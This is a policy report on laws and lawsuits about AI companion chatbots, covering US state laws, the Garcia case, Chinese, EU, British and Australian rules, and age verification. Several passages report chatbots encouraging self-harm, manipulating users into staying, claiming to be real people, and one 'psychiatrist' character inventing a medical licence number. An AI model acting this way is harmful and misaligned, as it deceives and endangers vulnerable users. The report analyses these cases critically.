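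Neither California nor New York has a general exemption for entertainment or fiction. Both exempt customer-service bots and tools that a business uses internally. California also exempts bots used only for purposes such as productivity or technical assistance, along with smart speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses. New York exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help.

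Rijo concludes that whether the laws apply depends on what a product does, not how it is labeled. New York's exemption for work tools is a partial exception because it depends on marketing as well as design. Selling a chatbot as a story therefore doesn't exempt an operator from the laws, though selling it as an office assistant might help it qualify for New York's exemption.

California exempts video game characters only if their replies are limited to the game. The characters must also be unable to discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or to keep up a conversation about anything else outside the game. An app marketed as a game would not qualify if its characters chatted with users about their day.

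Games that use language models could have trouble meeting the exemption's "cannot" requirement, because the models can produce text on almost any subject. Developers have to add filters, and the law does not specify whether a character still qualifies if a player gets past them. According to a California Legislature analysis, the bill lost some supporters after amendments exempted video games and smart speakers and replaced outside audits with self-reporting.

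An operator that avoids both definitions may still fall under a broader one elsewhere. Tobey and colleagues report that laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover bots that simulate human conversation, without requiring a continuing relationship. Most states exempt narrow functions, such as a limited feature of a video game.

### Five products under both laws

The table applies the two 2025 definitions to five typical products. No court appears to have ruled on how either definition applies to such products, so the answers rest on the definitions' wording alone. Operators would have to check the newer laws on minors separately.

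| Product | California's SB 243 | New York's Article 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Romantic partner app with memory | Covered | Covered if the partner asks emotional questions unprompted |
| User-made character in open-ended chat | Covered | Probably covered if the app remembers users and its characters ask about their feelings |
| Branching story with preset choices | Probably not covered | Almost certainly not covered |
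| Video game character | Exempt if it can talk only about the game | Covered only if it meets the whole definition |
| General assistant with memory | Probably covered | Unclear |

A romantic partner app is the easiest case because its whole purpose is a continuing relationship. Most of these apps also remember the user and ask how the user is feeling.

The duties stay with the operator even when a user wrote the character. California defines the operator as whoever makes the platform available, and New York defines it as whoever operates or provides the companion. The character could still affect whether New York's law applies, because the law covers only companions that ask emotional questions. Character.AI's "Psychologist" begins by asking what brings the user there, while a knight in a battle scene might never ask about the user's feelings. A library with millions of characters probably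 contains many that do ask about feelings.

A player in a branching story picks from a list of actions, so the software has no personal conversation to continue. That changes if the operator adds free chat. Character.AI's Series, for example, lets adults talk to the characters after each episode, and that chat could meet both definitions even though the episode itself does not.

Suppose a blacksmith in a game sells swords and forgets the player between visits. This character probably isn't a companion under California or New York law, even without California's exemption for games. If the blacksmith remembers the player's divorce and asks how they are coping, that exemption no longer applies. New York has no exemption for games, so the blacksmith could then be a companion in either state.

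General assistants are harder to classify. California's productivity exemption covers a bot used "only" for the listed purposes, but many people also use assistants for company. Before the governor signed the bill, Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* warned that the definition might cover virtual assistants and website chatbots. In New York, an assistant sold mainly for work might be exempt even if users confide in it. Mondaq's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* reads the law more broadly, as covering any chatbot that acts as a companion. That reading is hard to reconcile with the requirement that the system be designed to simulate a relationship.

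### Does escaping a duty remove the risk?

An operator can escape a duty without making its product much safer. This is fairly easy under New York's definition, which covers only products that have all three features.

| Change to the product | Effect on duties | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|
| Call it entertainment or label it fiction | None | Small, since people already confide in characters labelled as fiction |
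| Stop characters asking emotional questions | New York's law no longer applies, but California's does | Users can still confide and become attached |
| Erase memory between sessions | New York's law no longer applies, and California's may not | Probably less attachment, but the software also loses earlier warning signs |
| Limit a game character to the game | California's law no longer applies | Less harmful talk if the filters work |
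| Replace typing with preset choices | Probably neither law applies | Much less confiding, but stories can still contain sex or violence |

The second change in the table would be the cheapest for many operators. If an operator stopped its characters from asking about feelings, Article 47 would no longer require it to detect when a user says she wants to die or to refer her to a crisis line, although she would be in just as much danger. New York could have covered products with any one of the three features, but the law would then have applied even to a language tutor that remembers past lessons.

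The exemption for game characters has a similar gap. A character that cannot discuss self-harm is less likely to encourage it, but the companion law does not require the character's operator to refer a distressed player to help. A developer could easily add a referral as an ordinary game message, outside the character's dialogue.

Preset choices remove more risk than the other changes because they leave little room for users to confide, but they don't make every story suitable for children. The Kentucky Attorney General alleges in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026) that Character.AI's Stories let minors set up scenarios involving explicit relationships and violence. This allegation matters to any operator planning to replace teenagers' chat with stories.

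An operator that is exempt from a companion law is still subject to older laws. SB 243 expressly leaves other legal duties in place, and families began suing Character.AI before California or New York had passed a companion law.

### Product liability, negligence and free speech

Families suing over chatbots mainly rely on two kinds of claim. Under strict product liability, a company must pay for harm caused by a defective product, even if it was careful. Under negligence, the family must show that the company had a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and so caused harm.

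A player can bring a product liability claim over a games console that catches fire, but usually not over a violent plot, because courts generally do not treat ideas or words as products. A companion app combines software with words, so a user who sues can compare it to the console, and the company can compare it to the plot.

Companies also rely on the First Amendment, which limits the power of the US government, including its courts, to punish speech. It protects the right to receive speech as well as to speak, so a company can argue that making it pay damages for a character's words would restrict what its users may read. FIRE, a free-speech group, says in its case summary *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that the amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades.

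### The Garcia case

Megan Garcia's lawsuit tested these arguments in a case where the companion was plainly a fictional character. Her son, Sewell Setzer, began using Character.AI in April 2023. He talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones* and used invented names from their world. Garcia alleged that he was addicted within a couple of months. He withdrew from his family and left his basketball team, and his therapist did not know about the app. He died in February 2024, shortly after last exchanging messages with one of the characters.

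In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the companies' requests to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decide whether they could support a claim, so Conway did not decide whether the app caused Setzer's death. The table gives her ruling on the main claims.

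| Claim | Garcia's argument | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Product liability | The app had a defective design | Can proceed over the app's design, but not over ideas its characters express |
| Failure to warn | She would have kept her son off the app had she known the dangers | Can proceed |
| Negligence | The companies released the app despite knowing the risks | Can proceed |
| Deceptive practices | Characters insisted they were real people | Can proceed |
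| Unjust enrichment | The companies profited unfairly from her son's fees and data | Can proceed |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | The companies' conduct was outrageous | Dismissed |

Conway separated the app's design from what its characters wrote. Garcia had complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave characters human mannerisms, and offered no way to exclude indecent content. Conway decided that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged defects. She drew on an earlier Florida case in which a person hit by a Lyft driver argued that the company's app had distracted the driver. The court there treated the app as a product because the claim concerned its design, not the ideas in it.

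The distinction between design and words is easy to apply to a missing age check, which expresses no idea. It is harder to apply to human mannerisms. Giving a character a stutter to make it seem nervous is a design choice, but novelists also use stutters to show nervousness. At trial, Garcia would have had to show that the design contributed to her son's death separately from the words.

The negligence ruling gives operators little reason to think an entertainment label would help. Conway rejected the idea that the company had taken custody or control of Setzer, as a hospital does with a patient. But she found that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the companies could control, which was enough for a duty of care at that stage. That reasoning does not depend on whether the operator calls its app a friend or a game.

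In her unjust enrichment claim, Garcia alleged that Character.AI took her son's subscription fees and personal data, then used the data to hold his attention and collect more. The companies replied that he got the premium service in return. Conway was not prepared to say that access to the app was adequate payment for his data. If other courts agreed, operators could face similar claims from free users, who also supply data.

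Google also remained in the case. Garcia alleged that Google employees had researched the dangers of an earlier model on which Character.AI's model was based, and that Google supplied computing services tailored to Character.AI. Conway found these allegations enough to support a claim that Google had aided and abetted the harm. A supplier that sells only standard computing services to a companion company would be harder to sue on that basis.

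### Did the judge rule that chatbot output isn't speech?

Conway accepted that Character.AI could defend its users' right to receive speech, much as earlier courts let a beer seller defend its customers' rights. But the company still had to show that its model's output was speech, and she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that it was.

Character.AI had compared its characters with those in video games, which the First Amendment protects. Conway asked how the two were alike. The Supreme Court protected games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and the player's interaction with the virtual world. The company had not explained how a language model's words did the same.

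Conway also drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett about social media. Barrett suggested that a company expresses its own choice when it uses software to remove posts it has decided to exclude. She was less sure that this holds when a company tells an AI model to remove "hateful" posts and leaves the definition to the model. Conway thought Character.AI's output was closer to the second situation, because no person had chosen the words.

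Critics thought the ruling gave speech too little protection. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that the ruling "misses the mark". FIRE called Conway's First Amendment analysis "cursory". In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, legal scholar Eric Goldman expected the ruling to encourage more lawsuits. He warned that early victories might give plaintiffs false hope, though he also thought such suits could destroy the AI industry.

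### The settlements

Garcia's January 2026 settlement covered Character.AI, Google and Character.AI's founders. ABC 17 News reported that the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, describes the agreements as settlements "in principle". According to JURIST, the Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the deal or reopen the case for good cause.

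As FIRE explains, a company that loses a request to dismiss a federal case has no automatic right to appeal immediately. Garcia's case therefore ended without an appeals court deciding whether the app was a product or its output was speech. Other courts may follow Conway's reasoning but don't have to. The settlements are weak evidence of fault, since a company may pay to avoid legal fees, bad publicity or a worse precedent.

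The speech question has since come up in a case against OpenAI. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a man plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known the man's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). She replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). A decision on whether ChatGPT's output is speech would matter to companion operators too.

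### Kentucky and Pennsylvania

A family that sues has to connect the product to one person's injury. A state can often avoid this difficulty by suing over a business practice that endangers or misleads the public.

Kentucky's lawsuit against Character.AI treats the entertainment label as part of the alleged deception. It alleges that the company marketed a dangerous product as harmless "interactive entertainment", even though the chatbots encouraged self-harm and exposed children to sexual content. It also quotes the company's support pages, which told users that characters "are good at pretending to be real". On this theory, an operator that sells a companion as entertainment can face greater liability if it knows of serious risks and doesn't disclose them.

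Kentucky is suing both founders as well as the company, and accuses them of misusing children's data. It wants the court to order changes to the company's practices and make the defendants give up their profits. It also wants $2,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law.

Another Kentucky case suggests that these claims could survive early challenges. A state court let a suit over TikTok's allegedly addictive design go ahead under the same consumer law, according to State AG Report's *TikTok Can't Scroll Past Kentucky's Lawsuit*. The court rejected TikTok's defences under the First Amendment and Section 230, a federal law that largely protects websites from liability for what other people post. The comparison is imperfect because the TikTok claims concern features such as infinite scrolling and autoplay, while many of the complaints about Character.AI concern what its characters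 wrote.

Pennsylvania's case is narrower and tests the fiction defence more directly. In the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026), the state describes how an investigator searched Character.AI for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He told Emilie that he felt sad, empty and tired, and it offered to book an assessment. Emilie claimed to have a Pennsylvania medical licence and gave a false licence number. By mid-April 2026 users had exchanged about 45,500 messages or other interactions with the character.

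Pennsylvania accuses Character Technologies of practising medicine without a licence and wants a court order to stop it. The state's medical law does not require proof that anyone was hurt. The company replies that its characters are fictional and meant for role-play, and that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer, according to the law firm Dechert.

The company has a reasonable argument, because an actor who plays a doctor isn't practising medicine. Emilie's description openly set up a scene, and the investigator had created a character of his own to talk to it. But he also asked a factual question about its licence, and Emilie answered with a specific licence number, which contradicted the general disclaimer and could have misled someone who wanted real treatment.

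Neither state's case appears to have produced a ruling on whether the fiction defence works. Character.AI's bankruptcy does not necessarily end the cases, since states can usually continue suits that enforce public protection laws, although bankruptcy rules restrict how they collect money. Two days after the filing, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale had to address safety and privacy. They repeated the charge that the company had marketed the product as harmless entertainment while knowing its risks, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

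### Is a companion like a novel?

Operators have a strong argument that role-play deserves the same protection as other fiction. Adults read novels about suicide, abuse and obsessive love, and courts do not hold the writers liable whenever a vulnerable reader is harmed. The Supreme Court protected video games even though players influence what happens, so interactivity alone does not remove protection. If operators were liable for every upsetting scene, they would probably remove dark themes for everyone, including adults who chose them.

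The main counterargument is about who is speaking. A novelist chooses each sentence, but nobody at a companion company reads a character's reply before the user does. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* cites researchers who argue that a language model's output isn't speech because it doesn't express an intention to communicate. That may go too far, since people at the company choose how to train the model, and users write the personas and half the conversation. Human expression is involved even if no person wrote the final sentence.

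A companion responds to what each user confides, including illness or loneliness, while a novel gives every reader the same text. In testimony to a Senate committee, Garcia (2025) objected to chatbot memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". Because an operator can process what users reveal, it can also detect signs of danger, which a publisher cannot do.

This difference supports some duties better than others. An operator can check ages and refer people in crisis to help whether or not a character's words are protected speech. Courts would have more reason to worry about free speech if a state banned adults from role-playing a tragic love affair. In a case like Emilie's, the operator could allow the medical drama but have the software step out of character when a user asks whether the doctor's licence is real.

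## What do China, Europe and other jurisdictions require?

China regulates emotional dependence directly and protects users of every age. European authorities rely on data protection law and a general ban on harmful manipulation. Britain and Australia began by regulating illegal or sexual content. In November 2026 Australia's Parliament passed a broader law, after the lower house amended it to cover children's dependence on chatbots.

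| Place and law | What it mainly regulates | Who enforces it | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, measures on human-like interaction services | Emotional dependence, at any age | Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies | 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) |
| Italy, under the EU's data protection regulation | Use of personal data | The data protection authority, or Garante | €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
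| European Union, AI Act | Harmful manipulation, and telling users that a chatbot is AI | Mainly national authorities | €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| United Kingdom, Online Safety Act | Illegal content and content harmful to children | Ofcom, the communications regulator | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| Australia, age-restricted material codes | Children's access to sexual and other adult content | eSafety Commissioner | A$49.5 million |
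| Australia, Digital Duty of Care Act | Foreseeable serious harm | eSafety Commissioner | Potentially billions of dollars |

### How China regulates dependence

The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued the final measures on April 10, 2026, and they took effect on July 15. Carnegie Endowment (2026) called the December 2025 draft a significant expansion of Chinese AI regulation, which had earlier focused on how AI affected controls on internet content.

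The final text, which a law firm translated into Japanese in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), covers services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. It excludes customer service, work assistants, education and research tools that don't involve such interaction. An operator must:

- not indulge users so much that they become dependent or addicted and their real relationships suffer
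- not make replacing social contact, controlling users' minds or inducing dependence a goal of the service
- remind users prominently that they are talking to AI when it finds signs of excessive dependence
- remind users to watch their time after every two hours of continuous use
- stop promptly when a user asks to leave, without prolonging the conversation

The last rule would cover manipulative goodbyes, including the hint of "one more thing" that California's and New York's laws may not cover. But it applies when a user asks to exit through an on-screen control, a voice command or a keyword, and it is unclear whether "I think I'll log off now" counts.

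The rule about goals may be harder to enforce. An operator that trains its model to bring users back, as CHAI did, could say it was only trying to make a better product. Regulators will get some evidence from the safety assessments operators must file when they launch a service, change it significantly, or reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment covers how long people use the service, but Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* points out that it has no separate category for dependence. A regulator might therefore not learn whether people who chat for three hours a day find it hard to stop.

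The measures don't limit what operators may charge adults, but they prohibit psychological manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their interests. This could cover a character that begs for expensive gifts.

### Crises, minors and older users in China

China's draft rules required a human to take over the conversation when a user explicitly raised suicide or self-harm (Cyberspace Administration of China, *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知*, 2025). The final rules dropped this requirement. They require the operator to intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact when the user is clearly in life-threatening danger or faces a major financial loss. For extreme distress short of that, the software must produce calming messages and encourage the user to seek help. Dropping the human takeover probably saves operators a lot of money,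 since they would have needed trained staff at all hours.

The draft allowed emotional companions for minors with a guardian's consent, but the final measures ban virtual partners and relatives for all minors. Operators need a parent's consent to provide other companion services to children under 14. They must also provide a minor mode with time limits and reminders of reality, and let guardians receive safety alerts, see a summary of use, block characters and limit spending.

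The final text loosens the draft's rules for older people by dropping a ban on companions that simulate an older user's relatives. It encourages companionship services for older people, but requires operators to guide them towards healthy use, display the risks clearly and answer their requests for help. It does not specifically forbid a companion that imitates a widow's late husband, though the general rules on dependence still apply.

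*人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) criticises the measures for loose definitions and for using a single standard to decide who is vulnerable. It proposes also considering users' mental state. That would help a grieving 30-year-old, who gets none of the extra protections for minors or older people, but the operator would have to find out that she was grieving.

### What the Chinese measures have changed

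The largest AI companies closed features that the measures do not ban for adults. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* that ByteDance and Alibaba had announced they would withdraw user-made characters from Doubao and Qwen before the deadline. Tencent had already done so with Yuanbao on June 30. In March, Doubao had about 345 million monthly active users and Qwen about 166 million, though only some used the characters.

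Just Security attributes the closures partly to uncertainty about what "sustained emotional interaction" means. All three companies kept their general assistants. Characters are an extra for these companies, so removing them may cost less than complying. Dedicated companion apps don't have that option because characters are their main product. Smaller apps kept running.

ByteDance directed Doubao's users to its companion app, Maoxiang. In minor mode, Maoxiang offers only four characters, all tutors. But its privacy policy of July 15 says only that the app "may" require age verification, and users or guardians generally have to turn on minor mode themselves.

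No penalty under the measures appears to have been reported. In April, before the measures took effect, regulators punished three platforms for failing to label AI-generated content, with steps including warnings and orders to fix the problem, according to China Daily's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). One was the "Cat Box" app, according to GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (2026). "Cat Box" is the literal English translation of Maoxiang.

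The fines are small, at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for an operator that refuses to correct a violation or commits a serious one. The maximum rises to 200,000 yuan when a violation endangers life or health and causes harm. At its August 2026 revenue, Character.AI would have earned that amount in about four hours. Losing the service would cost an operator far more. Regulators can order it to stop providing the service, and app stores must act against apps that break the rules, for example by refusing to list them.

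The measures protect only the public in China, so they would not protect Talkie's overseas users, even though its operator, MiniMax, is Chinese. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) considers the measures unlikely to apply to foreign operators.

### Italy's case against Replika

In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Replika to suspend its service in the country because of risks to children, according to Insurance Journal (2025). On April 10, 2025, it fined Luka, Replika's operator, €5 million and ordered it to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

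The GDPR allows a company to process personal data only on certain legal grounds, such as consent or the need to fulfil a contract. Luka, the provider of the Replika chatbot, had not identified which ground covered each use of its users' data. Its privacy policy mentioned contracts, consent and legal authorisation only vaguely, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority fined Replika chatbot provider Luka EUR 5 million*.

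The Garante also found that the policy did not properly inform users and that Luka had no age check, although it said it excluded minors. These failings date from before February 2, 2023, according to *AI*, a summary by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). Replika later added an age check, but the Garante judged it still deficient. The Garante also announced a separate inquiry into the data processing behind Replika's language model, including the model's training.

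None of these violations depended on whether users had become attached to Replika, so the Garante could have brought much the same case against a shopping app that collected children's data. An operator could therefore fix every violation in the decision and still sell a companion that encourages dependence.

### What the European Union bans

The EU's AI Act comes closer to regulating dependence. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only when the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed choice, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. An operator can break the rule without intending that effect on users' behaviour.

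Most manipulative goodbyes would probably not meet the test for harm, because even the most effective one in experiments delayed people only briefly. A character whose pleas keep a distressed user awake every night, or persuade him to spend his rent money, would be a much clearer case of harm.

Article 5 also bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, again only if significant harm is likely. Loneliness isn't on that list, so a lonely adult with no other vulnerability may have to rely on the general ban.

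Since August 2026, providers have also had a separate duty to make sure people know they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious. The provider of an app marketed as an "AI girlfriend" could argue that it needs no further notice. The maximum fine for a breach is €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

The European Commission has also been planning a Digital Fairness Act to update consumer law, though the plan imposes no duties. The Commission's 2025 consultation on the act covered addictive design and virtual currencies, so the act could affect how companion operators earn money from adults. For example, it could require apps that sell gems to show the price of each message in ordinary money.

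### Britain's gap for private chats

The UK's Online Safety Act mainly covers search engines and services where users share content with each other. It applies more clearly to Character.AI, where people publish characters for others to use, than to an app where each user talks privately to one companion.

In February 2026 the government said it would "shut a legal loophole" by applying the Act's duties on illegal content to all AI chatbot providers, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). In March it opened a consultation on children's digital lives, covering possible new restrictions on chatbots, stronger age assurance and limits on risky features. Neither step changed the law by itself.

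Duties on illegal content would cover a character that encourages suicide, because doing so is a crime in Britain. A character that tells a lonely user every evening how much it missed her would fall outside those duties, though limits on risky features could cover it, depending on which features the government chose.

### How Australia moved from content towards dependence

Australia's codes on age-restricted material took effect for AI companions on March 9, 2026. Industry drafted the codes, and they became enforceable when the eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator, registered them. A companion service must either prevent its characters from producing sexually explicit and similar material or use appropriate age assurance. It must also provide crisis and mental health information. eSafety's *Age restricted Material Codes fact sheet* (2026) says the regulator will take action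 against "systemic non-compliance". A company that disobeys a direction to comply can be fined up to A$49.5 million.

eSafety had already used a different power to question operators. On October 16, 2025, it sent legal notices to the companies behind Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, which faced penalties of up to A$825,000 a day if they did not answer. It reported in March that none of the four had robust age checks. Chai, Chub AI and Nomi did not direct users to crisis support when they detected self-harm in what users wrote. Nomi and Chub AI had no dedicated safety staff or moderators.

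All four companies changed their products or promised to:

| Service | Response after the notices |
|---|---|
| Character.AI | Added age assurance in Australia and removed chat for under-18s |
| Chub AI | Withdrew from Australia |
| Chai | Restricted free chat and required a subscription |
| Nomi | Promised further age assurance |

The notices may not have caused every change. Character.AI announced its ban on teenagers' chat less than two weeks later, but the ban applied beyond Australia and the company was also facing American lawsuits. Chai's response shows how a safety rule can change a revenue model. A subscription makes access harder for children without a payment method and spares the company the compute cost of free users, but it does not address dependence among paying users.

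Australia's Digital Duty of Care bill goes further: on October 28 the House of Representatives amended it to cover chatbot conduct that "simulates emotional intimacy and encourages or fosters a child's dependence" in place of human relationships, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026). Parliament passed the bill in November, and large companies could face multibillion-dollar fines, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026).

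If the Senate left the amendment intact, the rule is narrower than some headlines suggested. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* notes that the rule does not stop children from using chatbots. A warm character would not break the rule unless it also encouraged dependence that replaced human relationships. Such encouragement will be difficult to prove without an agreed test for dependence.

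TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create ‘emotional intimacy’* reports that critics called the proposal an "Orwellian" system of censorship. The criticism would be stronger if the amendment covered adults' conversations. The first powers to take effect under the new law concern faked nude images and removal notices, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*, so they do not test the rule on dependence.

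### Does detecting dependence mean reading intimate chats?

An operator can remind users of the time after two hours simply by timing their use. Recognising dependence is harder because many of its signs, such as giving up friends or panicking when apart from the character, appear mainly in what people write. The main objection to a duty to detect dependence is that it makes operators search some of their users' most private conversations and draw conclusions about their mental health. Users who know that the app might contact a parent may also stop being honest with it.

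China's draft measures required operators to assess users' emotions and how dependent they were. The final measures leave that out, but operators must still be able to warn of excessive dependence and respond when they find it, so they still have to look for it.

The software already processes every message in order to answer it, but this doesn't require the operator to keep a record of how dependent each user is. Such a record could leak, or the operator could use it to sell gems to the people least able to refuse.

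Regulators can also restrict what operators do with the data. China requires encryption and access controls, lets users copy and delete their chats, and bans operators from sharing chats with third parties without consent unless the law provides otherwise. Operators also need separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information from chats. These rules reduce the risk of leaks and misuse, but the operator still learns something the user may have wanted to keep private. In the EU, an operator would also need a legal basis for this monitoring, and the GDPR sets stricter conditions for health data.

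The response can also depend on how serious the danger is. Zhang Jiyu, a law scholar at Renmin University, suggests supportive replies for general risks and alerts to designated contacts for serious ones, as quoted in Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). This approach limits the harm from false warnings. Suppose 2% of an app's one million users are dependent, and a detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag 16,000 dependent users and 49,000 others, so three quarters of its warnings would be wrong. Calling a relative after each warning would seriously breach the trust of many users who were not dependent, while showing them a pop-up would only be a nuisance.

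An operator could protect privacy by monitoring only how long people chat, but the research on wellbeing and loneliness suggests that chat time by itself is a poor guide to who needs help.

Regulators can avoid much of the problem by checking the product instead of its users. An inspector could open test accounts, say goodbye a few hundred times and record whether the character tries to stop the user from leaving, much as De Freitas and colleagues did. These tests would not identify a particular user in trouble, so an operator would still need software that checks messages for signs of suicide. That monitoring is easier to justify than scoring everyone's dependence, because the danger is immediate and the operator can refer a user to a crisis line without telling anyone else.

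## Do age checks, reminders and crisis protocols work, and what do they cost?

Face scans keep out most children aged 13 to 15 but often misjudge the age of people close to 18. Asking users to type their birth date keeps out only the children who answer truthfully. Crisis protocols vary widely, and when Australia's regulator questioned four companion operators, none gave a numerical error rate for its detection tools. The main drawback of most safeguards is that companies lose users, some of whom move to small services with weaker checks.

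### Four ways to check an age

The cheapest way to check a user's age is to ask them to type a birth date or tick a box. This costs almost nothing, but a child can get past it by lying.

A behavioural estimate uses information the operator already has, such as login details, activity and what the person writes. For *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026), researchers posed as users of different ages in 1,050 experiments with five general chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, and asked each one to guess the user's age. When a supposed child mentioned an age, birthday or school year, 93% to 99% of the guesses were right. With only indirect clues, such as homework questions or favourite programmes, accuracy rose from 19% to 42% as the conversation went on. None of the chatbots blocked the supposed child. The experiments focused on children under 13, so they don't show whether software can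 tell a 17-year-old from an adult.

In a face scan, software estimates the user's age from a live selfie. An identity document gives a date of birth, and the operator can compare its photograph with a selfie. Documents are the most reliable of the four methods, but some adults don't have one and others won't want to connect their legal name with intimate chats.

### How often does a face scan get it wrong?

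The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Age Estimation Test Report* (2025) found that in an Australian test, software from Persona, the company Character.AI uses for face scans, had an average error of less than two years for people aged 11 to 20. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) reports a larger error of three to five years for the best algorithms on teenagers in 2024. Even with Persona's smaller error, the software could still estimate that a 17-year-old is an adult.

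The table applies Persona's error rates to an imaginary service with a million users. It assumes 20,000 users at each age from 13 to 17, 60,000 at each age from 18 to 23, and 540,000 aged 24 or older. The operator lets in everyone whose estimated age is 18 or older.

| Actual age | Mistake | Error rate | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Minor gets in | 4.7% | 950 |
| 14 | Minor gets in | 7.5% | 1,500 |
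| 15 | Minor gets in | 9.7% | 1,940 |
| 16 | Minor gets in | 34.1% | 6,810 |
| 17 | Minor gets in | 52.7% | 10,540 |
| 18 | Adult blocked | 26.1% | 15,670 |
| 19 | Adult blocked | 36.5% | 21,920 |
| 20 | Adult blocked | 25.5% | 15,290 |
| 21 to 23 | Adult blocked | 2.5–4.2% | 6,500 |
| 24 and over | Adult blocked | 0% (assumed for 24) | 0 |

In total, the scan lets in about 21,700 of the 100,000 minors and blocks about 59,400 of the 900,000 adults. Both mistakes would be more common on a service with more users in their late teens. The trial had only 135 faces of 16-year-olds and 167 of 17-year-olds, so the rates for those ages could be off by about eight percentage points either way.

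The errors also varied with skin tone. The software let in 23% of minors in the darkest group and 14% in the lightest. It blocked 10% of adults in the darkest group and 28% in the lightest. It may have estimated higher ages for people with darker skin, although differences in the groups' actual ages could also explain some of the gap.

Operators can catch more minors by raising the threshold and asking anyone who looks younger for another proof of age. The trial recommends a margin of at least two to three years. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tests software with a threshold of 25. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the best software wrongly let in 1.7% of underage people in that test. In the institute's first round of results, in 2024, the figures ranged from 4.7% to 35.3%, according to Biometric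 Update.

At a rate of 1.7%, only about 1,700 of the minors in the example would get in, and better software would reduce that number. But at least 360,000 adults would have to prove their age another way even if the software estimated every age perfectly, because anyone it estimates to be under 25 needs a further check.

### Character.AI's rollout

Character.AI first estimates users' ages from their logins, activity and information from other companies, according to PiunikaWeb. Users it can't clear this way may have to verify their age through Persona, which keeps identity documents for a week and doesn't show them to Character.AI.

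Character.AI gave few details when it announced its plan for age checks in October 2025. Megan Garcia, who had sued the company, called the plan "meaningless without transparency" (Bloomberg Government, *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*, 2025). In November, some adults received warnings that they would lose access to chat, though they had no way yet to prove their age (PiunikaWeb, 2025).

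Character.AI's age checks became stricter in April 2026, according to a Robo Rhythms blog post, *Character AI Locked Your Account*. The company reportedly let some existing users read their chats but not continue them until they passed a face scan, and asked for identification from those who looked young. By October, the checks were among the main complaints in 500 recent App Store reviews summarised by *Character.AI Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives*. Reviewers also complained about advertisements and chats that failed to load.

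While adults complained about lockouts, a test by Deepsee.io found that the age check was easy to bypass, PPC Land reports. Its researchers registered an under-18 account on a new Android device, and the app correctly refused open-ended chat. They then made a second account on the same device with an adult birth date and had full access within minutes.

Both reports can be true if the system depends on behaviour. The software has plenty of evidence about someone with four years of chats, though some of it is misleading, and none about a new user. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) points out that behavioural estimates work only after a child has used a service for some time. Deepsee.io's test lasted only minutes, so Character.AI might have flagged the second account later. The company could close the gap by treating every new user as a minor until a check proves otherwise,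 but many adults would then be asked for a face scan before they had tried the product.

### Store age ratings

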